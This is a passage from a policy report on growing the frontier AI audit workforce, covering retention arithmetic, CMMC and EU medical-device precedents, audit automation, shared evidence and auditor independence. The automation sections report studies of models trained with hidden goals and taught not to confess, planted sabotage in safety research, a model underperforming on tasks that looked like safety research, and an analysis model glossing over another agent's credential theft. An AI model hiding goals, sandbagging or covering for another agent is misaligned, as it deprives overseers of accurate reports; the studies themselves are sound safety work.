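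The companies being audited also have to recognize an auditor's credential. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* reports that the founding leaders of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors all came from the US, the UK, the EU and Canada. If the same jurisdictions ran accreditation for frontier auditors, it would do little to increase the number who could work at the six Chinese developers.

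### Why senior staff and retention matter more than applicants

Suppose that there are 150 auditors, that 20 percent leave each year, and that the goal is to have 400 in three years. About 77 of the original auditors would still be there at the end (150 × 0.8³ = 76.8). If *q* people qualify each year, and newcomers leave at the same rate from the year after they qualify, the total after three years is

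76.8 + *q* × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = 76.8 + 2.44*q*.

Reaching 400 auditors would take about 132 newly qualified ones a year. Fellowships alone produce more than 15 times that many people, so there should be enough applicants.

But newcomers need someone to train them. If 50 of the 150 auditors are senior enough to supervise, and each can train two people a year, at most 100 can qualify annually. The total then reaches only about 320. Each row of the next table except the last changes one assumption.

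| Case | Newly qualified each year | Auditors after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seniors, 20 percent leave each year | 100 | 321 |
| Twice as many applicants | 100 | 321 |
| 60 seniors | 120 | 370 |
| Only 10 percent leave each year | 100 | 380 |
| Each senior trains three people | 150 | 443 |
| Nobody replaces the seniors who leave | 100, then 80, then 64 | 269 |
| 60 seniors and only 10 percent leave | 120 | 435 |

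Doubling the number of applicants does not change the total, although it might let auditors choose better ones. Halving departures adds about 60 people. Hiring ten more seniors adds about 50, or five for each hire. If a senior leaves at the start, the field loses that person and about five people they would have trained, not counting those who would have left anyway.

Having each senior train three people rather than two is the least trustworthy way to pass 400, though it looks the easiest. Trainees who get a third less attention may take longer to qualify or qualify with less skill. Training also takes time from audits. If each trainee needs a quarter of a senior's working time, 50 seniors with two trainees each will spend the equivalent of 25 full-time jobs training them. The whole field can now supply only about 25 to 80 full-time auditors, so a serious training effort would noticeably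 reduce the number of audits in its first year. Unless funders pay for that lost time, seniors will understandably put audits before training.

The starting figures are also generous, since 150 is near the top of the estimate for today's pool. Starting with 80 auditors and 25 seniors, and with 20 percent leaving, the total after three years would be about 163. That could be enough to audit eleven developers twice a year and review their releases, but not to keep a standing team at each of the leading five.

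AI safety organisations already have too few experienced people to supervise the many junior researchers that fellowships supply, so they tend to hire only those who can work independently from the start. This is sensible for each organisation, but it leaves nobody with a strong reason to train the rest.

Senior auditors are difficult to keep because developers want the same people and can offer them shares, which independent audit organisations can't match. A long ban on joining an audited company would reduce departures, but it would also put off some applicants. Audit organisations could also try to keep people by letting them publish, move between kinds of audit and spend part of the year on research. These measures are cheap compared with replacing a senior auditor, which takes years.

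Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. As well as a total headcount, the reports should give how many people have left, where they went, and how many of those who remain can supervise others.

### Defence contractors and a suspended mandate

The US Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check that its suppliers protect sensitive information. At first, suppliers could assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, many would have needed an outside assessor to check them against 110 security controls, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026).

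About 80,000 suppliers needed this certification. Smith (2026), in *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, reports 92 authorised assessment organisations in December 2025. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reports 103 by May 2026. Suppliers needed a new assessment every three years, so each of the 103 organisations would have had to complete about 260 a year, or five a week. An IT executive whom Host interviewed estimated that only about 1 percent of the suppliers that needed certification had it.

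Experts disagreed about how bad the shortage was. Two of the experts Host interviewed thought the programme needed thousands of assessment organisations to bring down fees. One of them, Trey Hodgkins, said many small businesses paid $50,000 to $100,000 for an assessment and the advice to prepare for it. But Thomas Graham of Redspin, an assessment company, denied that waits were long. Redspin's next opening was about six months away, and he considered it normal to book six to ten months ahead.

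Graham may have been right about the queue even if there was a shortage of auditors. Poireault cites a 2025 survey in which only 1 percent of contractors felt fully prepared for the audits. Most weren't ready to book an assessment, so they hadn't yet joined the queue. If they had all rushed to prepare before the deadline, the wait would surely have been much longer.

The US Government Accountability Office had warned in March that the department had no plan for a shortage of certified assessors in the private sector. The department agreed to prepare for such external problems, but on 13 July it suspended the requirement, four months before it was due to start. A memo of 3 September then told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

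*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the effect on small businesses, rather than the shortage of assessors, as the main official reason for the pause. MeriTalk reports a government estimate that certification cost a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 without one. If the two groups of businesses are comparable, about two-thirds of the cost of certification with an outside assessment came from meeting the standard and checking it internally, and more assessors would not have reduced that part.

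In October the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. One, the head of a five-person company, said he had been quoted almost $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

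The price problem hardly applies to frontier AI. OpenAI could easily afford an audit whose price could ruin a five-person company, and there are only eleven frontier developers to audit, compared with 80,000 suppliers.

The vetting of cybersecurity assessors for the Pentagon is a closer parallel. The Pentagon's inspector general examined 11 assessment organisations and found that the department and its accreditation body had authorised some before checking every requirement. Two had not signed the required agreements and codes of conduct, according to Shaw (2026), in *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*. The inspector general also wanted the accreditation body to verify that certified assessors worked for the organisations that listed them. The same check would be useful in frontier AI, where several firms could each list the same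 few model testers.

The suspension also hurt the organisations that had prepared for the mandate. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a Redspin survey in which about 22 percent of contractors had delayed certification or slowed down considerably. The other 78 percent were continuing or already had their certificates, though Redspin sells assessments and has an interest in reporting this. Frontier auditors have so few possible clients that suspending a law could remove most of their expected work at once. Anyone who remembers CMMC may wait until a mandate takes effect to train auditors, which would be too late.

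### Medical devices in Europe

The EU's experience with medical devices shows that accreditation can cause a shortage of auditors. Manufacturers of riskier devices need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to check the devices. After a French company was caught selling breast implants filled with industrial silicone, the EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, which required existing notified bodies to qualify again before they could issue new certificates.

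The first notified body, an organisation that certifies medical devices, qualified under the EU's Medical Device Regulation in January 2019, about 20 months after the law came into force. When the new rules began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Manufacturers had to replace nearly 23,000 old certificates by May 2024. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. A certificate commonly took 13 to 18 months, and manufacturers complained of much higher costs.

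In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers could use the extra time only if they applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. This was better than a simple postponement because companies couldn't use the extension as a reason to do nothing.

The numbers are again far larger than in frontier AI, but the sequence is very similar. California's timetable leaves about eight months between publishing the criteria for verification organisations and the deadline for certifying them. Approving the first European body under the new rules took more than twice as long. If METR or Apollo spent most of a year waiting for approval, the state would have fewer usable auditors than it has today. California could avoid this by provisionally approving organisations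 with a good record, as long as the approval expired after about a year.

The EU extended its deadline for medical devices partly because hospitals might have run out of devices that patients needed. A deadline for AI may be firmer, because delaying a new frontier model would mostly cost its developer money, although the developer and its customers would no doubt dispute this.

### Internal-control audits after Enron

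The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors of US listed companies to give an opinion on the companies' internal controls over financial reporting, such as rules on who can approve a payment. Unlike the EU, the US had plenty of qualified people. The four largest accounting firms already audited more than three-quarters of listed companies. But few of their staff had done this kind of audit, and the detailed standard for it received final approval only in June 2004, five months before the first companies had to comply.

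Costs were far higher than expected. The Securities and Exchange Commission had estimated that the managers' share of the work would cost an average company $91,000 a year. Financial Executives International, a professional association, then surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, of which $1.3 million went to the auditor. The comparison exaggerates the error, because the survey covered much bigger companies and a wider range of costs. Even so, accountants admitted that many of them had tested too much, partly because they were unsure what inspectors would expect.

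The audits became cheaper with practice. In 2007, regulators replaced the standard with a shorter one that required auditors to concentrate on the largest risks, and the average cost in the association's survey for that year was about $1.7 million. Small companies never had to have these audits, because regulators postponed the requirement for them several times and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

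This is probably the closest of the three cases to frontier AI, because the clients were large companies and the auditors lacked a method more than they lacked staff. The first audits under the Illinois law may also be slow and expensive, and auditors who fear being blamed may check many things that don't matter. Trial audits during 2027 would let them learn what is worth checking before the law applies. The parallel is weaker on numbers, because an accounting firm can move thousands of people from one kind of audit to another, whereas frontier auditors have no other staff to draw on.

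A mandate gives people a reason to train as auditors only if they believe it will take effect. Legislators could make the date more credible by requiring less at first. For instance, they might require an AAL-1 audit of every covered developer in the first year, and add AAL-2 audits of the leading developers once a stated number of lead auditors had qualified. Illinois's date is 13 months away, which is long enough for an experienced model tester or security auditor to train if they start supervised work now, but not for a student who starts a degree next autumn.

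## How much audit work can be automated, shared or reused?

New auditors take a long time to train, but existing ones could do more audits by handing part of the work to AI systems or by not repeating work that somebody else has already done well. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that they apply the same methods at every company.

### What AI systems can do at each step

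The table divides an audit into seven tasks, with a rough judgement of what AI systems can do in each by late 2026.

| Task | What AI systems can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | List a company's claims and suggest tests for them | Decide what matters; negotiate access |
| Document review | Search and summarise thousands of pages; flag contradictions | Judge whether the documents are complete and genuine |
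| Running evaluations | Write, run and score tests | Decide whether a test measures the right thing |
| Reading transcripts | Sort more material than people could ever read | Check the important passages; look for what the software missed |
| Interviews | Prepare questions; compare answers with records | Win people's trust; notice evasion |
| Judgement | Argue for and against a conclusion | Decide how much evidence is enough; answer for the conclusion |
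| Reporting | Draft text and figures | Verify each statement; agree redactions |

Automation works best when auditors already know what they are looking for. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that builds tests for a behaviour researchers name in advance, such as flattery. In 88 percent of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model to look for anything worrying and found seven of the ten behaviours researchers had planted, but a person still had to review the many transcripts it picked out.

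Finding a hidden goal without any hint was much harder. A single agent found it in 13 percent of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Anthropic had used the same puzzle to develop the agent, so even these figures may overstate its ability.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams had solved that puzzle, and it describes a broader test. The researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and taught the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each version and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the agent could only chat, and in 58 percent with the best extra tool. On the models hardest to audit, the average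 across all tools was 22.2 percent. A newer model would probably do better, but allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor would have to follow up the wrong ones.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most realistic comparison between AI and human auditors. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them with a total of 33 deliberate flaws. Twenty-five human auditors got the full record of each project they examined, help from AI and 90 minutes of working time. They fully identified a flaw in only 17 percent of their chances to do so. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone and unable to run experiments, managed 32 percent. The sample is small enough that this lead could be luck, but software may now be at least as good at reading a long technical record as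 a person who is short of time, though both miss most of the flaws.

METR says its Hugging Face investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without such software. But one of its analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR didn't notice some of these errors for a while. It believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them.

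Interviews will probably be the last task auditors can hand over. METR's investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had compiled the data. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that some risks depend on a developer's live systems and everyday practices, which outsiders can hardly judge from files alone.

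### Five times faster on half the work

Let *a* be the share of an audit's hours that go on tasks AI can take over, and *k* the number of times faster those tasks become. Let *c* be the time people spend checking the automated work, as a share of the time the tasks used to take. Then

share of hours saved = *a* × (1 − 1/*k* − *c*).

Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours, and AI can automate half of that work and do it five times faster. The automated half falls from 500 hours to 100, but the other 500 hours remain, so the audit takes 600 hours. An 80 percent saving on the automated tasks therefore shortens the whole audit by 40 percent, less any time spent checking the results.

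| Hours AI can take over | Speed-up | Checking, as a share of the old time | Total hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 times | None | 40% |
| Half | 10 times | None | 45% |
| Half | Instant | None | 50% |
| Half | 5 times | A quarter | 27.5% |
| Half | 5 times | Half | 15% |
| Half | 5 times | Four-fifths | 0% |
| Four-fifths | 5 times | A quarter | 44% |

Beyond a certain speed, faster software saves little more time. Going from five to ten times faster saves another 5 percent of the hours, whereas cutting the checking from half to a quarter of the old time saves another 12.5 percent. For two audits a year at eleven developers, a 40 percent saving would reduce the number of auditors needed from about 51 to 31, and a 27.5 percent saving would reduce it to 37.

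Checking takes the most time per real problem found when real problems are rare. In the sabotage study, one suspicion threshold caught 51 percent of the sabotaged projects but also flagged 31 percent of the honest ones. Suppose an auditor applied a method with these error rates to 1,000 projects, ten of them sabotaged. It would flag about 312 projects, only five of them sabotaged. At two hours per check, the auditor would spend about 624 hours to find those five and would miss the other five.

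Auditors can save time by checking a random sample. If they examine 60 of the software's classifications and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 5 percent. This works well for thousands of small, similar decisions, but badly for a long account of an incident, where one mistake can change the meaning of the whole. Sampling also gives little protection against a model that is wrong only where it matters. METR's agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check, so they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. Deferring keeps *c* nominally low, but it leaves the conclusion less certain.

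### When the audited company supplies the assistant

OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts for METR. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

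METR also depended on OpenAI for practical help. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks hindered METR's work until the company let it use Sol without them, and OpenAI raised METR's speed limit tenfold over the three visits. OpenAI seems to have been generous, but a less willing developer could slow an investigation down without refusing any request. Other auditors could become dependent on developers too, since Brundage says that five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have offered AVERI free credits for their models.

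Using a rival's model would remove this conflict, but the auditor would have to send one company's secrets to its competitor. An open-weight model on the auditor's own machines would avoid both problems but would be somewhat less capable. Shenoy and colleagues found that more capable models generally identified more of the flaws, with a correlation of 0.84 across nine models. But a capable model may not use its full ability. They cite a report by OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when the tasks looked like safety research. For important findings, auditors should probably run models from two developers inside the audited company's secure systems and have a person examine the disagreements.

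Some models also make poor auditors because they avoid acting maliciously. *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes an agent that plays a malicious user, says existing auditor models either refuse that role or fail to draw out harmful behaviour. Either failure makes the tested model look safer than it is.

### The same mistake at every company

A human auditor's blind spot affects the companies that person audits. If every auditor used the same model, they could miss the same kinds of problems at all eleven developers, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

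Running the model again helps only modestly, because repeat audits tend to miss many of the same flaws. In the sabotage study, Fable 5.1 scored 37.1 percent on identifying flaws when partial answers earned half credit. Combining two of its audits raised the score to 45.5 percent, assuming someone could pick out the correct answers. If the two audits had missed flaws independently, the combined score would have been about 60 percent. Part of the gap arises because some flaws are hard for everybody, and 13 of the 33 were not fully identified by any human or AI.

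People and models miss somewhat different things. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no human spotted even partially, and the humans fully identified one that no model spotted. This is a good reason to keep some people reading raw transcripts even if software becomes better on average.

Automated tests may also be easier for a model to recognise, because thousands of conversations from one generator are likely to share a style. Auditors can reduce this risk by varying the generator and borrowing details from real use. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could plant marked "canary" items in the tests to detect later whether a model had trained on them.

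### Cheaper audits may become deeper audits

Even if automation reduces the work per task, it may not reduce the number of auditors needed. Without automation, METR would have read only a small fraction of the Hugging Face transcripts or declined the job, so automation did not free its investigators for other work.

Suppose an AAL-2 audit takes 2.5 auditor-years and automation cuts this by 40 percent, to 1.5. If auditors then examine twice as many models in the same detail, the work rises to 3 auditor-years. They would know far more about the company, but the shortage of auditors would be slightly worse than before automation. A funder who wants more companies audited therefore has to set the scope of each audit before counting the savings.

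### Sharing evidence, contracts and tools

A developer that expects several auditors could reduce audit work without using AI by preparing one package of evidence and keeping it up to date. The package would include model versions, test results, release decisions and incident reports. Engineers would answer each routine question once, and auditors could start work sooner.

Using a common package makes an audit less independent, because the company chooses what goes in. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI shared 1,196 from a broader search for any agent that had used the message board, some of which METR already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the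 relevant activity on the board. Every user of a common package should run a similar check and be free to ask for more material.

Ready-made evidence can also narrow an auditor's thinking. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent transcripts from Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 percent. Agents that read this material questioned the model about a third as often as before, and half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri. However, they got better at finding some behaviours. Human auditors could reduce the same risk by forming their own hypotheses before opening the package.

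Standard contracts would save lawyers' time, which was one of the largest costs in AVERI's pilot with Google. Charnock and colleagues recommend contract templates and a named person at each company to coordinate the auditors' visit. Common terms would also make it harder for a developer to shop around for an undemanding auditor. However, a weak publication clause in a template would weaken every audit that used it.

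Tools are easier to share than evidence because they needn't contain anyone's secrets. Brundage gives the example of BenchRisk, which rates the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a company's confidential tests and vouch for their quality without revealing them. Anthropic has worked to release its test-building agent and other evaluation materials to other developers and outside parties. This is useful, but if most auditors adopted these materials, Anthropic would have shaped how auditors examine it and its rivals. Auditors should therefore keep some private tests of their own, even though this duplicates work.

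### One audit for several jurisdictions

Medical-device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. An authorised organisation checks a manufacturer against common requirements and the rules of each country where the manufacturer sells devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the report in place of a routine inspection but can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem.

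A similar arrangement for frontier AI could save much of the 30 auditor-years that California, Illinois and the EU would need each year for separate AAL-2 audits of the four leading developers. If one shared audit took 2.5 auditor-years per developer, and each jurisdiction's extra questions added 0.25 per developer, the total would be 13 auditor-years. The saving would depend on how far the rules overlap. An Illinois audit would check whether a developer complied with the state's Act, while the EU's code calls for evaluations of models, so the shared part might be fairly small at first.

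If three governments relied on a single audit, fewer outsiders would see each company's secrets, which would help security. But a mistake by the auditor would mislead all three governments, while separate auditors might catch one another's mistakes. Developers would also look for the most lenient jurisdiction that the others recognised. To reduce these risks, the governments could agree on who appoints the auditor, and each could repeat a small part of the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members of the body that oversees auditors, so that no single government controls it.

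### Shared laboratories and specialists

Auditors could also share secure testing environments like the one in AVERI's pilot with Google. Building a new one for each audit would be wasteful, because the code review and much of the legal work could serve many audits. Brundage and colleagues point to regulators' own test facilities for food, medical devices and car emissions as precedents.

A shared facility would tempt thieves because it would hold many auditors' test questions and perhaps several companies' model weights. A flaw in its hardware could also undermine every audit run there. The trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute relied on one type of Nvidia chip. Two facilities with different hardware would be safer but would save less.

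Specialists can serve several lead auditors in much the same way. Suppose four lead auditors each need a biosecurity expert for ten weeks a year. One person could do all four jobs if the dates didn't clash, whereas four experts would each have little audit work for most of the year. But that person would learn the secrets of up to four competing developers, and might overlook the same weakness at each of them. If the expert fell ill, all four audits could stall.

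Responsibility can also become unclear when the lead auditor trusts the specialist's result and the specialist assumes the lead has checked how it fits the wider conclusion. The contract should therefore name who is responsible for each finding. Two experts who swapped companies every year would cost more than one, but each might notice what the other had missed.

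## Can coverage grow without lowering the quality of audits?

Suppose a developer has a serious failing that one auditor in five would overlook. If only one auditor is available, the developer has a 20 percent chance of a clean report. If it can sound out five auditors and hire the most lenient, the chance rises to 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵), and with ten it is 89 percent. The chance rises because the developer has more choice, even though the average auditor is as good as before.

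This assumes that the developer can tell which auditors are lenient before it signs a contract. It often could tell from preliminary meetings and each auditor's earlier reports. A larger supply of auditors is therefore safest when someone other than the developer chooses the auditor.

Competition on price does similar damage. An AAL-2 audit priced at $1 million takes about 2.5 auditor-years. A rival who skipped the slowest checks might finish in 1.5 and charge $600,000. A developer that mainly wants a certificate would take the cheaper and faster offer, and readers of the published report couldn't tell that a year of work was missing. Careful auditors would then have to cut their hours or lose clients.

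New auditors also need written procedures, and the faster the field grows, the more it will rely on them. A checklist keeps beginners from forgetting obvious checks, but developers can prepare for it, and an auditor who has completed it has an excuse if something goes wrong. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, argued in the same article that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done just for show.

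Both are probably right. A law can force a company to let auditors do a thorough job, but it can't make the auditors curious. One compromise is to treat the checklist as a minimum and reserve perhaps a fifth of the hours for whatever the auditor finds suspicious. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change the scope during the audit, because a company can technically meet its commitments while a narrow audit misses the critical risks.

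### Why the usual revenue limit doesn't fit

An audit firm that can't afford to lose a client will hesitate to displease it. Accountants therefore watch what share of a firm's annual fees comes from one client, typically against a benchmark of 10 or 15 percent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher benchmark because there are so few developers.

With two audits a year, each of the four leading developers would pay an estimated $2 million, and each of the other seven about $900,000.

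| An audit firm's clients | Total fees | Share from one leader |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven developers | $14.3 million | 14% |
| The five American developers | $8.9 million | 22% |
| Two leaders and two others | $5.8 million | 34% |
| One leader | $2 million | 100% |

Even a firm with a worldwide monopoly would break the 10 percent limit. To audit one leading developer and stay within it, a firm would need $18 million a year from other work. A large general firm such as Accenture could easily earn that much but a specialist could not, so a strict limit would favour general firms over the people who know most about frontier models.

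International ethics rules for accountants offer a more flexible model. If a listed client accounts for more than 15 percent of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must disclose this and have another accountant review its work. After five years, the firm generally has to resign. A version for frontier AI audits could set the threshold at 30 percent, which would let specialist firms keep working while someone else reviewed their work.

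Auditors depend on developers for access, and no revenue limit addresses that. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". METR takes no fees for its assessments, so it would meet any limit, but it would lose much of its work if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped inviting it.

### Should licensed private companies do the verifying?

Fathom, a US policy non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, proposed a market of "independent verification organisations" in June 2025. The government would set safety outcomes and license private verifiers to check for them. Developers could opt in, and a certificate would partly protect them from liability. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had described a similar idea in 2023, under which governments would require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator.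 Scholl points out that Hadfield and Clark's regulators could penalise a developer, whereas Fathom's verifiers could do little except refuse a certificate and lose the customer.

Supporters of these markets have a reasonable case. Governments struggle to match the pay of AI companies and are slow to change technical rules. Private verifiers could hire faster and compete to invent better tests, while elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Freedman adds that verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics. Scholl calls this fanciful, because the safety of vaccines hasn't kept them out of politics. But a verifier's finding can help a court or a customer even if politicians keep arguing about it.

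Scholl's comparison with the credit-rating agencies before 2008 is much harder to answer, and research on other markets supports it. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that when a third agency, Fitch, took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

Car emissions tests in New York are even closer to Fathom's plan, because the state sets the limits and licenses private garages, and drivers choose where to go. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined about 28 million of these tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars.

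Freedman partly agrees with his critics. He told CNBC that without government oversight verifiers might start "rubber-stamping" to please the large laboratories. His plan relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. But, as Scholl notes, the government had certified the rating agencies too. The threat is also weak if regulators notice failures late.

A regulator that judged verifiers only by whether AI catastrophes occurred might not notice a lax one for decades. Suppose a lax verifier doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 to 2 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without one would then be 90 percent with a careful verifier and 82 percent with the lax one, so the regulator could hardly tell them apart. Public standards based on outcomes therefore aren't enough, and somebody has to inspect the verifiers' work.

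Assigning verifiers to developers would stop them from shopping around. Scholl objects that random assignment would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation in Fathom's plan. But verifiers could still compete if a public body gave them test cases with planted faults and sent more work to those who found the most. They would then compete to find problems rather than to please developers, who would no longer be their customers. The test cases would be expensive, and the scheme would need more verifiers than exist today.

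Private verifiers therefore seem acceptable if developers don't choose them and a certificate doesn't reduce a developer's liability. The FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill that Fathom helped to draft, relies on private verifiers. CNBC reports that OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports the idea. That support is a good reason to read first the clauses on who selects and pays the verifier, though it doesn't prove that the bill is weak.

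### Audits without the power to compel change

CDT's September paper warned of capture, in which regulated companies come to control those meant to check them. Its co-author Miranda Bogen, who doubts that outside testers alone can change companies, cited the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Giving auditors legal power over companies would answer Bogen's doubt but make capture more likely. A developer would have far more reason to influence an auditor who could block a release worth $50 million to it than one who could only publish a critical report. It is safer to have auditors report the problems they find and a public authority order the company to fix them. California's November recommendations would work roughly like this.

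Auditors without legal power can still give companies a reason to disclose information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count it against a company when it refuses access without a good reason. Investors already notice when an accountant qualifies an opinion, or declines to give one, because a client withheld evidence. This would work less well for a developer whose customers don't read audit reports, so Bogen is right that audits need other tools to support them.

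### Who should pay?

In the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. According to a summary of OpenAI's policy by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, OpenAI compensates outside testers with funding or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the results. Keeping payment independent of results is necessary, but an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract after a harsh report.

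Brundage and colleagues list several other payers. The weaknesses in the table are mostly inferences from each payer's interests.

| Who pays | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A pool funded by an industry levy | No developer can punish an auditor by withholding a fee | Developers may control the pool |
| A fund run by a regulator | A public body can direct money to neglected risks | Politicians can cut it |
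| Insurers | They lose money if an audit misses a failing | They don't pay for damage above the policy limit |
| Business customers | They want products that work | They care less about internal systems |
| Donors | They have no sales to protect | Their money and interests can shift |

The insurers' weakness matters most for catastrophes, because an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion has no more financial reason to prevent an accident that does $100 billion of damage than one that does $1 billion.

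The best evidence that it matters who pays also comes from credit ratings. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it too began to charge issuers in 1974, and then the difference disappeared. The timing suggests that charging issuers led to higher ratings, though the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong.

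A levy would be affordable. Two audits a year at all eleven developers would cost $14.3 million. Split equally among the five American developers, that comes to $2.9 million each, less than 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. If deeper audits cost ten times as much, an equal levy would be heavy for a company of that size, so the levy should rise with revenue.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, wants companies and governments to pool the money for audits, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Anthropic has also supported pooled funding. But if each developer can still choose its auditor, a lenient auditor will get more work even when the pool pays. In the pollution experiment in Gujarat, the researchers changed both how auditors were paid and how they were assigned, and reforms to frontier AI auditing should probably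 do the same.

Brundage and colleagues recommended no single funding model because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Many people now endorse pooled funding, but no pool appears to be paying frontier auditors yet.

### AEF-1, cooling-off periods and second auditors

AEF-1 is the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, AVERI, SecureBio and four other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment must not depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Evaluators also choose their own measures and methods rather than merely confirming the company's. The forum wants these terms to be a baseline for contracts.

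A common baseline makes it harder for a developer to play one evaluator off against another. However, the evaluators wrote AEF-1 themselves, and a developer can still hire someone who ignores it. No study seems to have tested whether evaluators who follow it do better work. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for more, including full editorial control and access for several groups at each company. Having several groups helps prevent developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, because they then gain little from one lenient report.

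Some evidence supports cooling-off periods. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams (2004) found signs of more aggressive accounting at companies whose officers or directors had been partners at their audit firm. The study can't show that the former partners caused this, because companies with something to hide may prefer to hire them.

Cooling-off rules should also bar a developer from buying its auditor for perhaps two years after an audit. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A small audit organisation that hopes for such an offer has a much stronger motive to please the developer than an employee who hopes for a job.

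Re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats part of the work, gives auditors a reason to be careful even when nobody else would notice careless work. Suppose an auditor saves $200,000 by skipping some checks. If a second auditor repeats one audit in ten and detects half of the skipped work, the chance of getting caught is 5 percent, so the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to make skipping unprofitable. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. A fine of that size would deter the same auditor only if the chance of getting caught were above about 27 percent.

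Losing accreditation would cost a specialist auditor far more than any likely fine. But the second auditor needs the original evidence, and by then the developer may have changed the model or ended access. Auditors would have to preserve records and model versions inside the company until the deadline for a repeat audit had passed. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to sign their findings. This has improved results in financial auditing and costs almost nothing.

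### Does inspecting the auditors help?

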